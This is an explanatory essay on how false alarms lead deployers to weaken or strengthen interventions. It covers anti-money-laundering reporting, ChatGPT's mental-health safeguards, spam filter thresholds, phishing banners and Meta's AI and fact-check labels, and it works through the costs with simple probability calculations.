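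Takáts proposes lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee makes banks pay for false alarms, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole without removing the incentive. More surprisingly, Takáts concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more and a bank that stays silent will already run a greater risk of being caught.

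American figures fit the model but don't prove it. Fines imposed by the agency that collects the reports grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports filed by banks and other depository institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the attacks of September 2001 changed much else in the same period, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered.

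Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, studied Italian banks before and after inspections. The inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This is evidence against the fear that pressure on banks produces only useless reports, but it is compatible with the model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive pressure ruins it.

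False alarms often hurt a company that runs a chatbot more than misses do. Refusing a harmless request loses goodwill, so c is high, and few misses lead back to the company, so IF is low. By the same inequality, the company gains by letting even fairly suspicious requests through. The remedy is then to penalize misses more heavily or make them easier to discover, not to penalize false alarms.

The same company may face incentives like a bank's when it writes cautions. Small print annoys hardly anyone, but leaving it out could lose the company a lawsuit. Takáts makes a similar point about product warnings: a missing warning can lead to damages, while an unnecessary one has no easily identifiable victim. A company could therefore add more cautions while weakening its refusals.

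### ChatGPT and mental health

A visible harm can quickly make misses a bigger concern than false alarms. In August 2025, after "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the content's severity. OpenAI said it was tuning the thresholds for blocking. A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

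Users complained within weeks. On 28 September, Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" and explained that the system might switch models mid-conversation. The reactions concerned responses from GPT-4o, a popular older model, so some users may have objected to losing a model they liked rather than to a false alarm.

On 14 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would relax the restrictions. He conceded that they had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", Sherwood News reported. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI could now relax them safely "in most cases" because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. He said verified adults would also get access to erotica around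 December.

This is unusually direct evidence that false alarms can lead a deployer to relax an intervention, because the deployer gave them as a reason. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A restriction on everybody would therefore produce many false alarms, because it falls almost entirely on other people. But false alarms were not the only complaint about the restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) linked the change to feedback that the chatbot had become less expressive.

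Whether the change weakened protection overall depends on how good the new tools were. Two weeks after Altman's statement, OpenAI reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses in several kinds of sensitive conversation. That suggests progress, but the company did not say how many harmless conversations its safeguards had wrongly caught before or after the update.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) provides better evidence of improvement in distinguishing risky conversations from harmless ones. It describes short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to the next. In tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, the notes improved the rate of safe responses by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between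 responses with and without the notes. In OpenAI's own tests, then, the notes reduced misses without obviously making responses worse for other users.

Most of OpenAI's other changes in 2026 were restrictive. In January it began predicting which users were under 18 to give them extra safeguards. In March it indefinitely postponed its erotica feature, "adult mode". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson saying that other work was a higher priority for more users. The Next Web (2026) reported another reason, which was that the age prediction was wrong about one user in ten. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that advisers had warned of unhealthy emotional attachment and suicide.

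A stricter version for teenagers, with automatic enrolment, followed in August (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). Misses attracted attention again in October, when the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that the promised guardrails were not working properly (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

At the end of October, OpenAI announced limits that accept false alarms by design. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will no longer give teenagers practical details about weapons or security systems, however innocent their question seems. It will also tell all users, including historians, less about past mass attacks, whatever their reason. Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers can at least prove their age through an outside company.

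### Other reasons to weaken an intervention

Competition could explain much of what OpenAI did in October 2025, including its decision to allow erotica. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) notes that rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI had already introduced more sexually explicit chatbots. Detection errors can't explain the decision, because a detector that correctly identifies erotica has not made a false alarm. They also can't explain why Meta loosened its hate-speech rules in January 2025.

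Politics doesn't explain the loosening well, because politicians were pushing for tighter restrictions. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors, and Hawley publicly ridiculed Altman's claim that ChatGPT had been restrictive. Political and legal pressure better explain the tightening. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, counts seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025. OpenAI has disclosed that a court later combined a number of mental health cases into a single proceeding in California.

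The cost of moderation is harder to separate from false alarms. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. A company in that position might raise its threshold for flagging messages to shorten the queue. When harm is rare, most of the messages in the queue are false alarms, so the company may care about false alarms because reviewing them costs money, even if no user complains.

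These explanations make different predictions. If false alarms are the cause, a deployer should weaken the interventions that misfire most and have less reason to do so once detection improves. If competition is the cause, changes should follow rivals' releases and also affect content the detector classified correctly. A deployer responding to politicians should change its interventions after an election or a threat, even if its error rates stay the same. One responding to the law should vary its interventions by jurisdiction. A deployer saving money on moderation should cut its review staff and lose correct alarms along with false ones.

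Outsiders would need counts of false alarms and misses for each kind of content, before and after a change, to test these predictions, and ideally dated internal records of the decision. It would also help to have a comparison like the one between tornado and thunderstorm warnings, using two interventions that the same deployer runs in the same market, only one of which draws many complaints about false alarms. If the deployer weakens the intervention that draws complaints and leaves the other alone, politics and competition become much less plausible explanations.

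## Spam filters: matching the strength of the action to the certainty

Email filters are an older example of deployers softening an intervention because of false alarms. Deleting a job offer by mistake harms the user, and mail systems have largely moved from deleting suspected spam to setting it aside. Setting a message aside is milder, but it can justify a lower threshold for acting, which lets the filter catch more spam.

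### From a message to a probability

Early filters looked for patterns written by hand, such as phrases typical of advertisements. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) proposed software that learns from messages people have already sorted. Their method, naive Bayes, starts from the base rate of spam and adjusts it for each word a message contains or lacks.

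Suppose one message in six is spam, so the odds are 1 to 5. A new message contains a word that appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. It also contains a word that appears in 10% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 5. Multiplying the odds by both ratios gives 20 to 1, or a spam probability p of about 95%.

The method is called naive because it treats each word as separate evidence. "Credit" and "card" often occur together, so a filter that counts both in full will be too confident. Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only if p was above 0.999, which should mean fewer than one mistake per 1,000 blocked messages. But in one of their tests, only 92.3% of the blocked messages were spam, according to *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000). The test was small, with about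 three mistakes among some 39 blocked messages, but that rate is still far above one in 1,000.

### Deriving the threshold

Most people would rather delete an advertisement by hand than lose a letter from their bank. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham estimated that losing a legitimate email is about ten times worse than receiving spam, and he compared a filter with false alarms to an acne cure that might kill the patient.

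Let 1 be the cost of letting a spam message through and λ the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking a message has an expected cost of (1 − p)λ, because the message is legitimate with probability 1 − p. Letting it through has an expected cost of p. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when (1 − p)λ < p, which rearranges to:

p > λ/(1 + λ)

This is the same rule as the threshold of 1/(1 + m) for acting on an alarm, with m = 1/λ. Using λ is more convenient here because a false alarm is usually the worse error.

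The size of λ depends on what the filter does with the messages it catches. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (2000), work through three possibilities:

- **Deleting the message:** λ = 999, so the threshold is 0.999. Most users would find the loss of a legitimate message unacceptable.
- **Returning it to the sender:** λ = 9, so the threshold is 0.9. The sender receives an apology and can repost the message to a private address, after solving a riddle such as naming the capital of France.
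- **Marking it as spam:** λ = 1, so the threshold is 0.5. The message stays in the mailbox, and neither error is much worse than the other.

A filter should therefore mark or return the example message, whose p is 95%, but should not delete it.

These values of λ are judgements rather than measurements. Graham's "order of magnitude" would make λ about 10 and the threshold about 0.91. The choice of λ also depends on whose interests the deployer considers. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* suggests that λ = 1 may be acceptable even for returned mail if the recipient doesn't care about the extra work for the sender.

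### What two mistakes cost

Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested a filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a mailing list for linguists. They divided the harm done without a filter by the harm done with one, so a result below 1 means the filter does more harm than good. Readers can calculate the number of legitimate messages blocked from the percentages they report.

| λ | Threshold | Words the filter used | Spam caught | Legitimate messages blocked | Cost without filter ÷ cost with it |
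|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 82.8% | 2 | 5.66 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 100 | 78.4% | 2 | 3.94 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 300 | 63.1% | 0 | 2.86 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 200 | 73.8% | 2 | 0.23 |

Two mistakes hardly matter if the filter only marks messages, but they make a filter that deletes messages much worse than no filter, because each mistake counts as much as 999 delivered spam messages and the collection contained only 481. The bottom row comes from a plainer version of the filter, but even the better version was worth using at λ = 999 only when it used exactly 300 words, a number nobody could in practice choose so precisely in advance. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter, despite its high precision, was not viable for deleting mail but was useful with a safety net.

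Replacing deletion with a milder action may be a sensible response to false alarms. In this test, marking spam instead of deleting it would raise the share caught from 63% to 83%, but only if the deployer also lowered the threshold. Softening the action while keeping the threshold at 0.999 gives up protection without catching any more spam.

Better ways to tell spam from legitimate mail were also available at the time. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* compared the hand-written patterns in Microsoft's Outlook with a learning filter on a collection of personal messages. The patterns caught about 53% of spam with 95% precision, and the learning filter did better on both measures in most of its settings.

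The calculation assumes that every action deals with spam equally well, which isn't true, since marked spam still sits in the mailbox. Suppose that an action prevents a share r of the harm from a spam message and does harm c to a legitimate one. It is then worth taking when:

p > c/(c + r)

If r = 1, this is the original formula with c in place of λ. But a notice with c = 1 that prevents only a tenth of the harm has a threshold of 0.91, about the same as for returning mail. A milder action justifies a lower threshold only if it reduces the harm to legitimate mail by a larger proportion than it reduces the protection from spam.

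### From deletion to quarantine and junk folders

Returning spam to its sender worked badly because spammers forge addresses, so the notices went to innocent people whose addresses had been used. *RFC 5429*, a technical standard for mail filters, tries to reduce this problem. It favours refusing a message while the other server is still trying to deliver it, which reduces the need for a separate notice.

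Deleting spam without telling anyone avoids this problem, but neither the sender nor the recipient finds out when a legitimate message is deleted by mistake. On a mailing list for mail administrators, Sherman (2008) quoted a summary of the mail standards that allowed silent discarding but "strongly discouraged" it.

*Spam filtering bcps*, a 2006 discussion among network operators, shows how worry about false alarms could lead an operator to weaken a filter. One operator defended deleting suspected spam silently and was willing to accept an error rate of less than one in a million, doubting that the US postal service could match it. But the operator was also considering a quarantine, where recipients could review their suspected spam, "to allay worries". If the claimed error rate was right, the pressure came more from fear of losing mail than from actual losses. This is one operator's account,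 though, and doesn't show why the industry changed.

Other systems divided messages into more than two classes. SpamBayes, a filter that built on Graham's ideas, added an "unsure" band between spam and legitimate mail, according to Egressif's *Spam filtering*. Microsoft's *Spam Confidence Level Threshold* describes how Exchange Server 2013, the company's mail software for organisations, let administrators set different thresholds for rejecting, deleting and quarantining messages. In 2019 Google began testing a control that let administrators choose whether forged messages sent to group addresses stayed in the inbox under a warning banner, went to the spam folder or were quarantined (Google, 2019).

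### What Outlook and Gmail do now

Microsoft's business mail service gives suspicious messages one of five verdicts, each with a default action. Spam and high-confidence spam go to the junk folder, as does bulk mail from senders who attract many complaints. Phishing and high-confidence phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or other information, go to quarantine. Users can release some quarantined messages themselves if their administrator allows it, but they can only ask an administrator to release high-confidence phishing.

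The defaults depend on harm as well as certainty. An ordinary phishing verdict leads to quarantine, while even high-confidence spam goes only to the junk folder. The formula supports this, because a stolen password does far more harm than an unwanted advertisement. If missing a phishing message is as bad as losing a legitimate one, λ is 1 and the threshold for a strong action is only 0.5.

Organisations can choose stricter settings. Microsoft's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP* describes a "Standard" preset that quarantines high-confidence spam and a "Strict" one that quarantines ordinary spam too. Administrators who write their own policy can choose silent deletion for most verdicts. Microsoft can also act on messages after delivery, so it can reverse some misses.

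Gmail moves untrustworthy messages to the spam folder and shows warnings on others. Google's *Advanced phishing and malware protection* describes extra checks for organisations, such as one for messages that use an employee's name but come from an outside address. The sender may be an impostor, or the employee may be writing from a personal account. By default, Gmail leaves these uncertain messages in the inbox with a warning banner. Administrators can instead send them to the spam folder, or to a quarantine that users can't see and an administrator reviews. The banners appear only in the web version of Gmail, so people who read their mail in another company's app don't see them.

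Google's *Help prevent phishing with pre-delivery message scanning* also describes a way to increase certainty before acting, an option that slightly delays suspicious messages while Gmail runs more checks. Some mail arrives late, but if the checks work, Gmail separates phishing from legitimate mail more accurately.

### Junk folders that nobody reads

Moving a message to a junk folder or quarantine is reversible only if the user finds it before it is deleted. Gmail deletes spam after 30 days, according to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, and Microsoft keeps quarantined messages for at most 30 days. Stony Brook University's *Moving a Gmail Message Out of Trash or Spam* recommends that staff and students check the folder for legitimate mail.

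The original threshold formula shows how much it matters whether users check their junk folders. Suppose that having to recover a legitimate message from the junk folder is 9 times as bad as receiving a spam message, and losing it is 999 times as bad. If users overlook one such message in ten, blocking a legitimate message is on average 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 999 = 108 times as bad as letting spam through, and the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.991. A deployer that sets its threshold on the assumption that everybody checks will block too much.

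Better filters can make this problem worse. Graham observed that the more spam a user receives, the less likely they are to notice a legitimate message among it. Users of a very good filter are also more likely to ignore everything it catches. Ignoring any one caught message is sensible, since almost all of them are spam, but the habit makes the remaining false alarms more harmful.

Unread spam folders also reduce what the mail provider learns. Google and Microsoft both let users report legitimate messages that the filter caught, and Microsoft trains its filters partly on user feedback. A user who never opens the folder can't report the legitimate messages in it, but will see every spam message that reaches the inbox. A mail provider that relies on complaints may therefore set its threshold for filtering too low, whereas a chatbot company that relies on them tends to set its threshold too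 high.

To make checking easier, Gmail puts a warning on each message in the spam folder explaining why the message is there. An explanation such as "the address looks very similar to that of a known sender" gives the user something specific to verify.

### Banners on all outside mail

Many organisations mark every message that comes from outside. Microsoft's version adds an "External" tag to mail from any domain the organisation has not registered as its own, according to Office 365 for IT Pros (2021). No detector checks whether the message is suspicious. A security checklist reproduced in Tenable's *6.2.3 (L1) Ensure email from external senders is identified* recommends the tag to help people proceed with more caution.

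The tag is more informative when less legitimate mail has it. Suppose all phishing messages and 60% of legitimate messages come from outside. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which is hardly any evidence by the clinical rule of thumb. If only 5% of an employee's legitimate mail comes from outside, the ratio is 20. The tag is also more useful on a message that appears to come from a colleague, because genuine messages from colleagues rarely have it.

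Infima's *Add an Inky-style caution banner to phishing tests*, a help page from a company that runs simulated attacks, calls a caution banner on all external mail "background noise" to users. That is a vendor's impression, but an experiment at a German university hospital provides better evidence. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, divided 7,044 staff accounts at random into 12 groups of 587. Everyone received a fake message about a voucher from the hospital's cafeteria. One group received it without any intervention, and 16.5% of them tried to log in on the fake website. The other groups each received one of 11 interventions, which included these:

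| Intervention | Reduction in login attempts |
|---|---|
| "External" in the subject line | 17% (not statistically significant) |
| "External" in the sender field | 24% (not statistically significant) |
| "External" banner in the message | 53% |
| "External" in all three places | 58% |
| Explicit phishing warning, plain text | 80% |
| Explicit phishing warning, coloured | 83% |
| Coloured warning that also replaced the sender's name with "untrustworthy sender address" | 94% |
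| Delivery to the spam folder | 90% |
| Links disabled | 61% |

The small tags had no clear effect, even though an offer from the hospital's own cafeteria should have looked odd with an "External" label. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that staff may not have recognised the tag as a security cue, and that the banner worked better because it gave more context. In an earlier round of fake messages, staff were about equally likely to try to log in whether the sender's address was internal or external, so many of them may not check the address or may not find an outside one suspicious.

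Explicit warnings may prevent fewer login attempts in practice than in the experiment, where the researchers attached them to every fake message, as if a detector had caught them all. A real detector misses some phishing, while an external banner appears on every message from outside. If the coloured warning prevents 83% of login attempts and the external banner 53%, the banner would prevent more overall if the detector caught less than about 64% of phishing messages.

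That comparison probably makes the banner look more effective than it is. Tolsdorf and colleagues did not measure false alarms or repeated exposure, and they regard their results as an upper limit on how well the interventions would work. Habituation should weaken the external banner most, because staff would see it on ordinary mail every day.

There is more evidence for warnings that appear only on suspicious mail. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long field study at a company, employees who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions in response to simulated phishing. Those who saw short warnings took 998, and those who saw detailed ones took 893, so the extra detail made little difference. In *Oh, sh\*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024), a study of people reading email in virtual reality headsets, participants felt they learned little or nothing from the general spam banner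 about whether a message was safe. Everyone who saw a more specific warning, such as one for likely phishing, used it when deciding what to do.

Organisations can make the external tag more informative by applying it to fewer messages. Microsoft's *Set-ExternalInOutlook* explains how administrators can exempt senders or domains. If regular business partners send most of the outside mail in the example above, exempting them might cut the share of legitimate mail with a tag from 60% to 10%. The likelihood ratio would rise from 1.7 to 10, as long as phishing messages still came from other addresses. Phishing messages sent from a partner's hijacked account would arrive untagged, so the organisation would fail to flag some attacks in exchange for a tag that people have more reason to notice.

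## Content labels on social media: vaguer words and less visible notices

Social networks learn about their false alarms quickly and publicly because users can see the labels on their own posts. A photographer whose picture is wrongly given an AI label can complain to the platform and show the mistake to thousands of followers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reworded, moved or dropped its AI labels and fact-checking notices several times since 2017. False alarms explain some of these changes much better than others.

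### "Made with AI"

Meta's AI label began with a video of President Biden. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of him exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta left it up. Its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule, because the policy covered only media altered with AI and this clip was edited without it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Board recommended labelling, rather than removing, AI-altered media that could mislead people.

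In May 2024, Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to uploads when its systems found signals that editing software leaves in a file's metadata (hidden information about how someone made the file), or when users declared AI use themselves. Meta did not try to judge which images could mislead. Checking metadata is easy enough to do for every upload. However, people can learn little from a signal of AI use about how much someone changed with the tool, and nothing about whether the result is deceptive. The looped Biden clip would have contained no such signal.

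Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that the photography site PetaPixel tested Adobe Photoshop's generative fill, which replaces part of a picture with AI-generated material, and triggered the label by editing only a "tiny speck". Lawler's *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’* reports that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on a picture he had taken on film about 40 years earlier. Meanwhile, many fully generated images escaped the label because not every image generator adds the signals. PetaPixel complained in *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* that Meta was in effect punishing Photoshop users more than people who generated whole pictures with Stable Diffusion.

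In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". It explained that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations" and gave minor edits with retouching tools as an example. Meta later submitted a case study to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on synthetic media. The summary in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* also reports that Meta reworded the label after creators were surprised to see it on content with minor AI edits.

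False alarms explain this change better than any of Meta's other changes to its notices. Meta gave them as its reason, and it acted within about two months of introducing the label. It also did not change the detector, so the same images received the new label. Users could tap "AI info" to learn more, but a Meta spokesperson told Engadget that the text behind the label would not change. That text described generative AI in general and gave no details about the particular picture. Meta said it was also working with other companies to make the labels better match its intent, but the new wording was ready sooner.

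### What readers learn from a vaguer label

Suppose that people upload 1,000 images. AI tools generated 100 of them, 200 are real photographs that somebody retouched with AI, and the other 700 involve no AI. A narrow label appears on 90 of the generated images and 10 of the retouched ones. A broad label appears on the same 90 generated images but on 150 of the retouched ones. If readers take "Made with AI" to mean that AI generated the whole picture, the two labels compare like this:

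| | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Images labelled | 100 | 240 |
| Labels that are true if worded "Made with AI" | 90% | 37.5% |
| Labels that are true if worded "AI info" | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that a labelled image is generated | 90% | 37.5% |
| Likelihood ratio for "generated" | 81 | 5.4 |

Rewording the broad label raises its accuracy from 37.5% to 100%, but the label stays on the same 240 images. With either wording, a reader who knew exactly how the label worked would raise their estimate of the chance that a labeled image is generated from 10% to 37.5%, which is useful but far from conclusive.

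Most readers don't know how the label works, so the wording still matters to them. Changing "Made with AI" to "AI info" stopped the label from misleading them about 150 photographs, but now they have to guess what happened to any particular picture.

The vaguer wording also makes the detector harder to judge. Someone who counted only false labels would score the broad "AI info" label as perfect and the narrow "Made with AI" label lower, though the narrow label tells readers far more about which images are generated. To make the label more informative, Meta had to separate retouched photographs from generated images, which it did two months later.

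### Moving the label into a menu

In September 2024, Meta moved the label into a menu on the post for images that AI tools had only edited, but kept it visible on images that AI tools had created. The July rewording had not settled the dispute because Meta hadn't changed which types of image received the label, as PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) pointed out.

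Meta explains on a help page that the signals in a file may show whether AI created the content or only modified it. If the signals are usually right, using them turns the broad label in the example into the narrow one. The visible label then appears on 90 generated images and perhaps 10 retouched ones with the wrong signal. The September change therefore made the label better at distinguishing generated images from retouched ones, for readers who want to identify the generated ones. Meta kept the vaguer wording "AI info" even though the change had removed most of the original reason for it, since "Made with AI" would now have been right for about 90% of the labelled images.

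The change weakened the labeling of edited images. Suppose that 8 of the 200 retouched photographs are deceptive, perhaps because somebody added a weapon to a protester's hand. The broad label would have appeared on about 6 of them. It was a weak warning because it also appeared on 234 other images, but the change left even those 6 photographs without a visible label. It would have been better to hide the notice for trivial edits and show it for edits that change what a picture appears to prove. Meta couldn't reliably distinguish the two from metadata alone, so it would have needed a different detector.

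Few people tap on a label even when they can see it. Meta counted how often "AI info" appeared on screen in the first 29 days of October 2024, and how often people clicked it or took some other action:

| | Times the label appeared | Actions | Roughly one action per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | over 380 billion | over 26 million | 15,000 appearances |
| Instagram | over 1 trillion | over 60 million | 17,000 appearances |
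| Threads | over 150 million | over 480,000 | 300 appearances |

Meta described this as "notable user engagement". The low rates suggest that very few people will look for the label's information in a menu, where they must already suspect something to check. The rates don't prove that people ignored the label, since they could read it without tapping, and anyone who had already seen the generic text had no reason to open it again.

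In February 2025, Meta began using a menu for labels on adverts too. It said it would start detecting adverts made with other companies' AI tools and put the "AI info" label in "About this ad", a section of the three-dot menu, which it called "a natural place for people to look" (Meta, 2025). There is little evidence that false alarms caused this decision. Advertisers, who are Meta's customers, may dislike a visible AI label even when it is correct.

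### What people assume about AI labels

The photographers' complaints make sense only if the label changes how people see a picture. Experiments on news headlines suggest that it might. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered people's ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written it.

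The effect of the "AI-generated" label was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, so participants did not treat the two labels as equivalent. Altay and Gilardi traced the distrust to an assumption that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. If people make a similar assumption about pictures, photographers have good reason to object to "Made with AI" on a retouched photograph, because the label misleads viewers about how the photographer made it and may also make them doubt that the scene was real.

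These experiments did not test "AI info" or photographs, so they can't show whether Meta's rewording helped. Vaguer words might lead fewer people to assume that AI made the whole picture. If people still assume that, the new wording would protect Meta from the charge of inaccuracy but do little for photographers.

Labels about how an image was made also don't show whether it is deceptive. For *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, Epstein and colleagues (2023) asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which content various labels should apply to. People most consistently connected "AI generated" with the use of AI, whether or not the content was misleading. They connected "deepfake" and "manipulated" more with misleading content. In its own case study, Google recommends prominent labels when deceptive content could do serious harm, but warns that simply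 stating whether AI made or edited something can sometimes make it harder to judge trustworthiness (Partnership on AI, *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*).

### Stricter labels in 2026

False alarms don't always lead to weaker labels. Meta's AI label had been getting weaker, but in 2026 it became stricter. At the start of the year, Meta required people to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but not images, though its systems could still add a label to an image. In May, Instagram began testing an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts. Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels* contrasted the new label's explicit wording with the "vague" AI info markers. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that by the end of August, Instagram had renamed the label "AI-generated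 profile" and was telling accounts built around an AI-generated person to add it or lose recommendations.

The detector still raised false alarms and missed generated images. *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026) said users reported in September that removing a background in Canva, a design tool, could trigger an "AI Content" label, while generated images went unlabelled. *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026), from the Spanish outlet Qué!, also described real photographs being labelled and synthetic ones being missed. Neither outlet measured how often the errors occurred.

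Three months later, on 2 December 2026, Meta raised the penalty. It announced that people must label photorealistic images as well as realistic video and audio, and that it would stop recommending posts that break the rule. Accounts that repeatedly break it may also lose recommendations. Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*, reports that minor AI edits and obviously stylised material such as cartoons are exempt. Instagram has also begun telling people before they post if a file contains AI signals, so they can correct a mistake.

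Meta expects further false alarms. Instagram admitted that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, warned that wider enforcement could produce more of them. Each one will also do more harm, because losing recommendations hurts a photographer more than carrying a label does. The reasoning used for spam filters therefore implies that Meta should be more certain before limiting a post's reach than before labelling it.

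When Instagram mistakes a photographer's real picture for a generated one, the photographer can ask for a review or add an AI label. Instagram says the label itself won't reduce a post's reach, so falsely labeling the picture may be the faster way to get it recommended again. Some false alarms would then lead to false labels that look voluntary, and Meta would have fewer appeals to help it learn about its errors.

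Public demand and regulation probably explain the stricter rules better than any change in error rates. Instagram said that people want to know whether realistic content is AI-generated. Meta had also promised in July 2026 to sign a European code on marking such content, although Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that a growing number of labels could overwhelm people. Meta may not enforce the new rules well. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, noted that its platforms were full of realistic AI videos it had not dealt with. Even so, Meta responded to visible failures to label AI content by extending its labelling rule to photorealistic images and raising the penalty, despite new complaints about false alarms.

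### From "disputed" flags to related articles

Facebook's fact-checking notices became milder much earlier, and for different reasons. In March 2017 the company began putting a "disputed" tag under news stories that outside fact-checkers had judged inaccurate (Morris, 2017, *Facebook 'Disputed News' Tag Goes Live*). In December it replaced the tag with related articles shown next to the story.

In *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, Lyons (2017) gave Facebook's two reasons for the change. Research suggested that a strong image such as a red flag "may actually entrench deeply held beliefs". In Facebook's own tests, people also shared a false story less often when they saw related articles than when they saw the flag. Lyons did not mention stories that fact-checkers had wrongly disputed.

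Three Facebook employees who had worked on the design gave a longer explanation, which The Washington Times (2017) reported. One of their complaints was that the flag was slow to appear, because at least two fact-checkers first had to rate a story false. MediaPost's *Facebook Drops "Disputed" Flags, Cites Bias Among Users* (2017) notes that related articles required only one fact-checker, which shortened the wait.

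Requiring one fact-checker instead of two lowers the threshold for showing a notice. Suppose each fact-checker recognises 80% of false stories and wrongly condemns 5% of true ones, and they make mistakes independently. If two must agree, they will catch only 64% of the false stories but wrongly condemn just 0.25% of the true ones. By requiring only one, Facebook accepted a greater risk of false alarms in order to catch more false stories sooner, and it used a milder notice for which mistakes would matter less. Marking suspected spam instead of deleting it involves the same trade-off.

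False alarms therefore explain almost none of the 2017 change, but Facebook's main stated reason was also weak. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that strengthened the false belief. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) found that a "disputed" tag made people rate false headlines as somewhat less accurate, generally whether or not the headlines suited their politics. A blunter "rated false" tag worked better, so Facebook could have made its flag clearer instead of replacing it.

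Facebook later did something close to that. In 2019 it announced more prominent labels for posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and by 2025 some labels covered the whole post until the reader clicked through. Facebook also showed these posts to fewer people, which Lyons reported typically cut a story's future views by 80%. Most of the protection may have come from this reduction, which readers couldn't see.

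### The implied truth effect

Labelling some false posts can make people trust unlabelled ones more. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this with 5,271 people recruited online. Some participants saw warnings on a portion of the false headlines, while a control group saw none. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but participants who saw warnings rated the remaining headlines, including false ones, as more accurate than the control group did.

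This can be a reasonable inference. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 headlines are false and fact-checkers put warnings on 50 of them. Before the warnings, a random headline has an 80% chance of being true. Afterward, a headline without a warning has an 84% chance (800 out of 950). But readers who believe that fact-checkers catch 90% of false headlines will expect only 20 to remain and will put the chance at almost 98%. The 150 false headlines that nobody has checked then gain far more credibility than they should.

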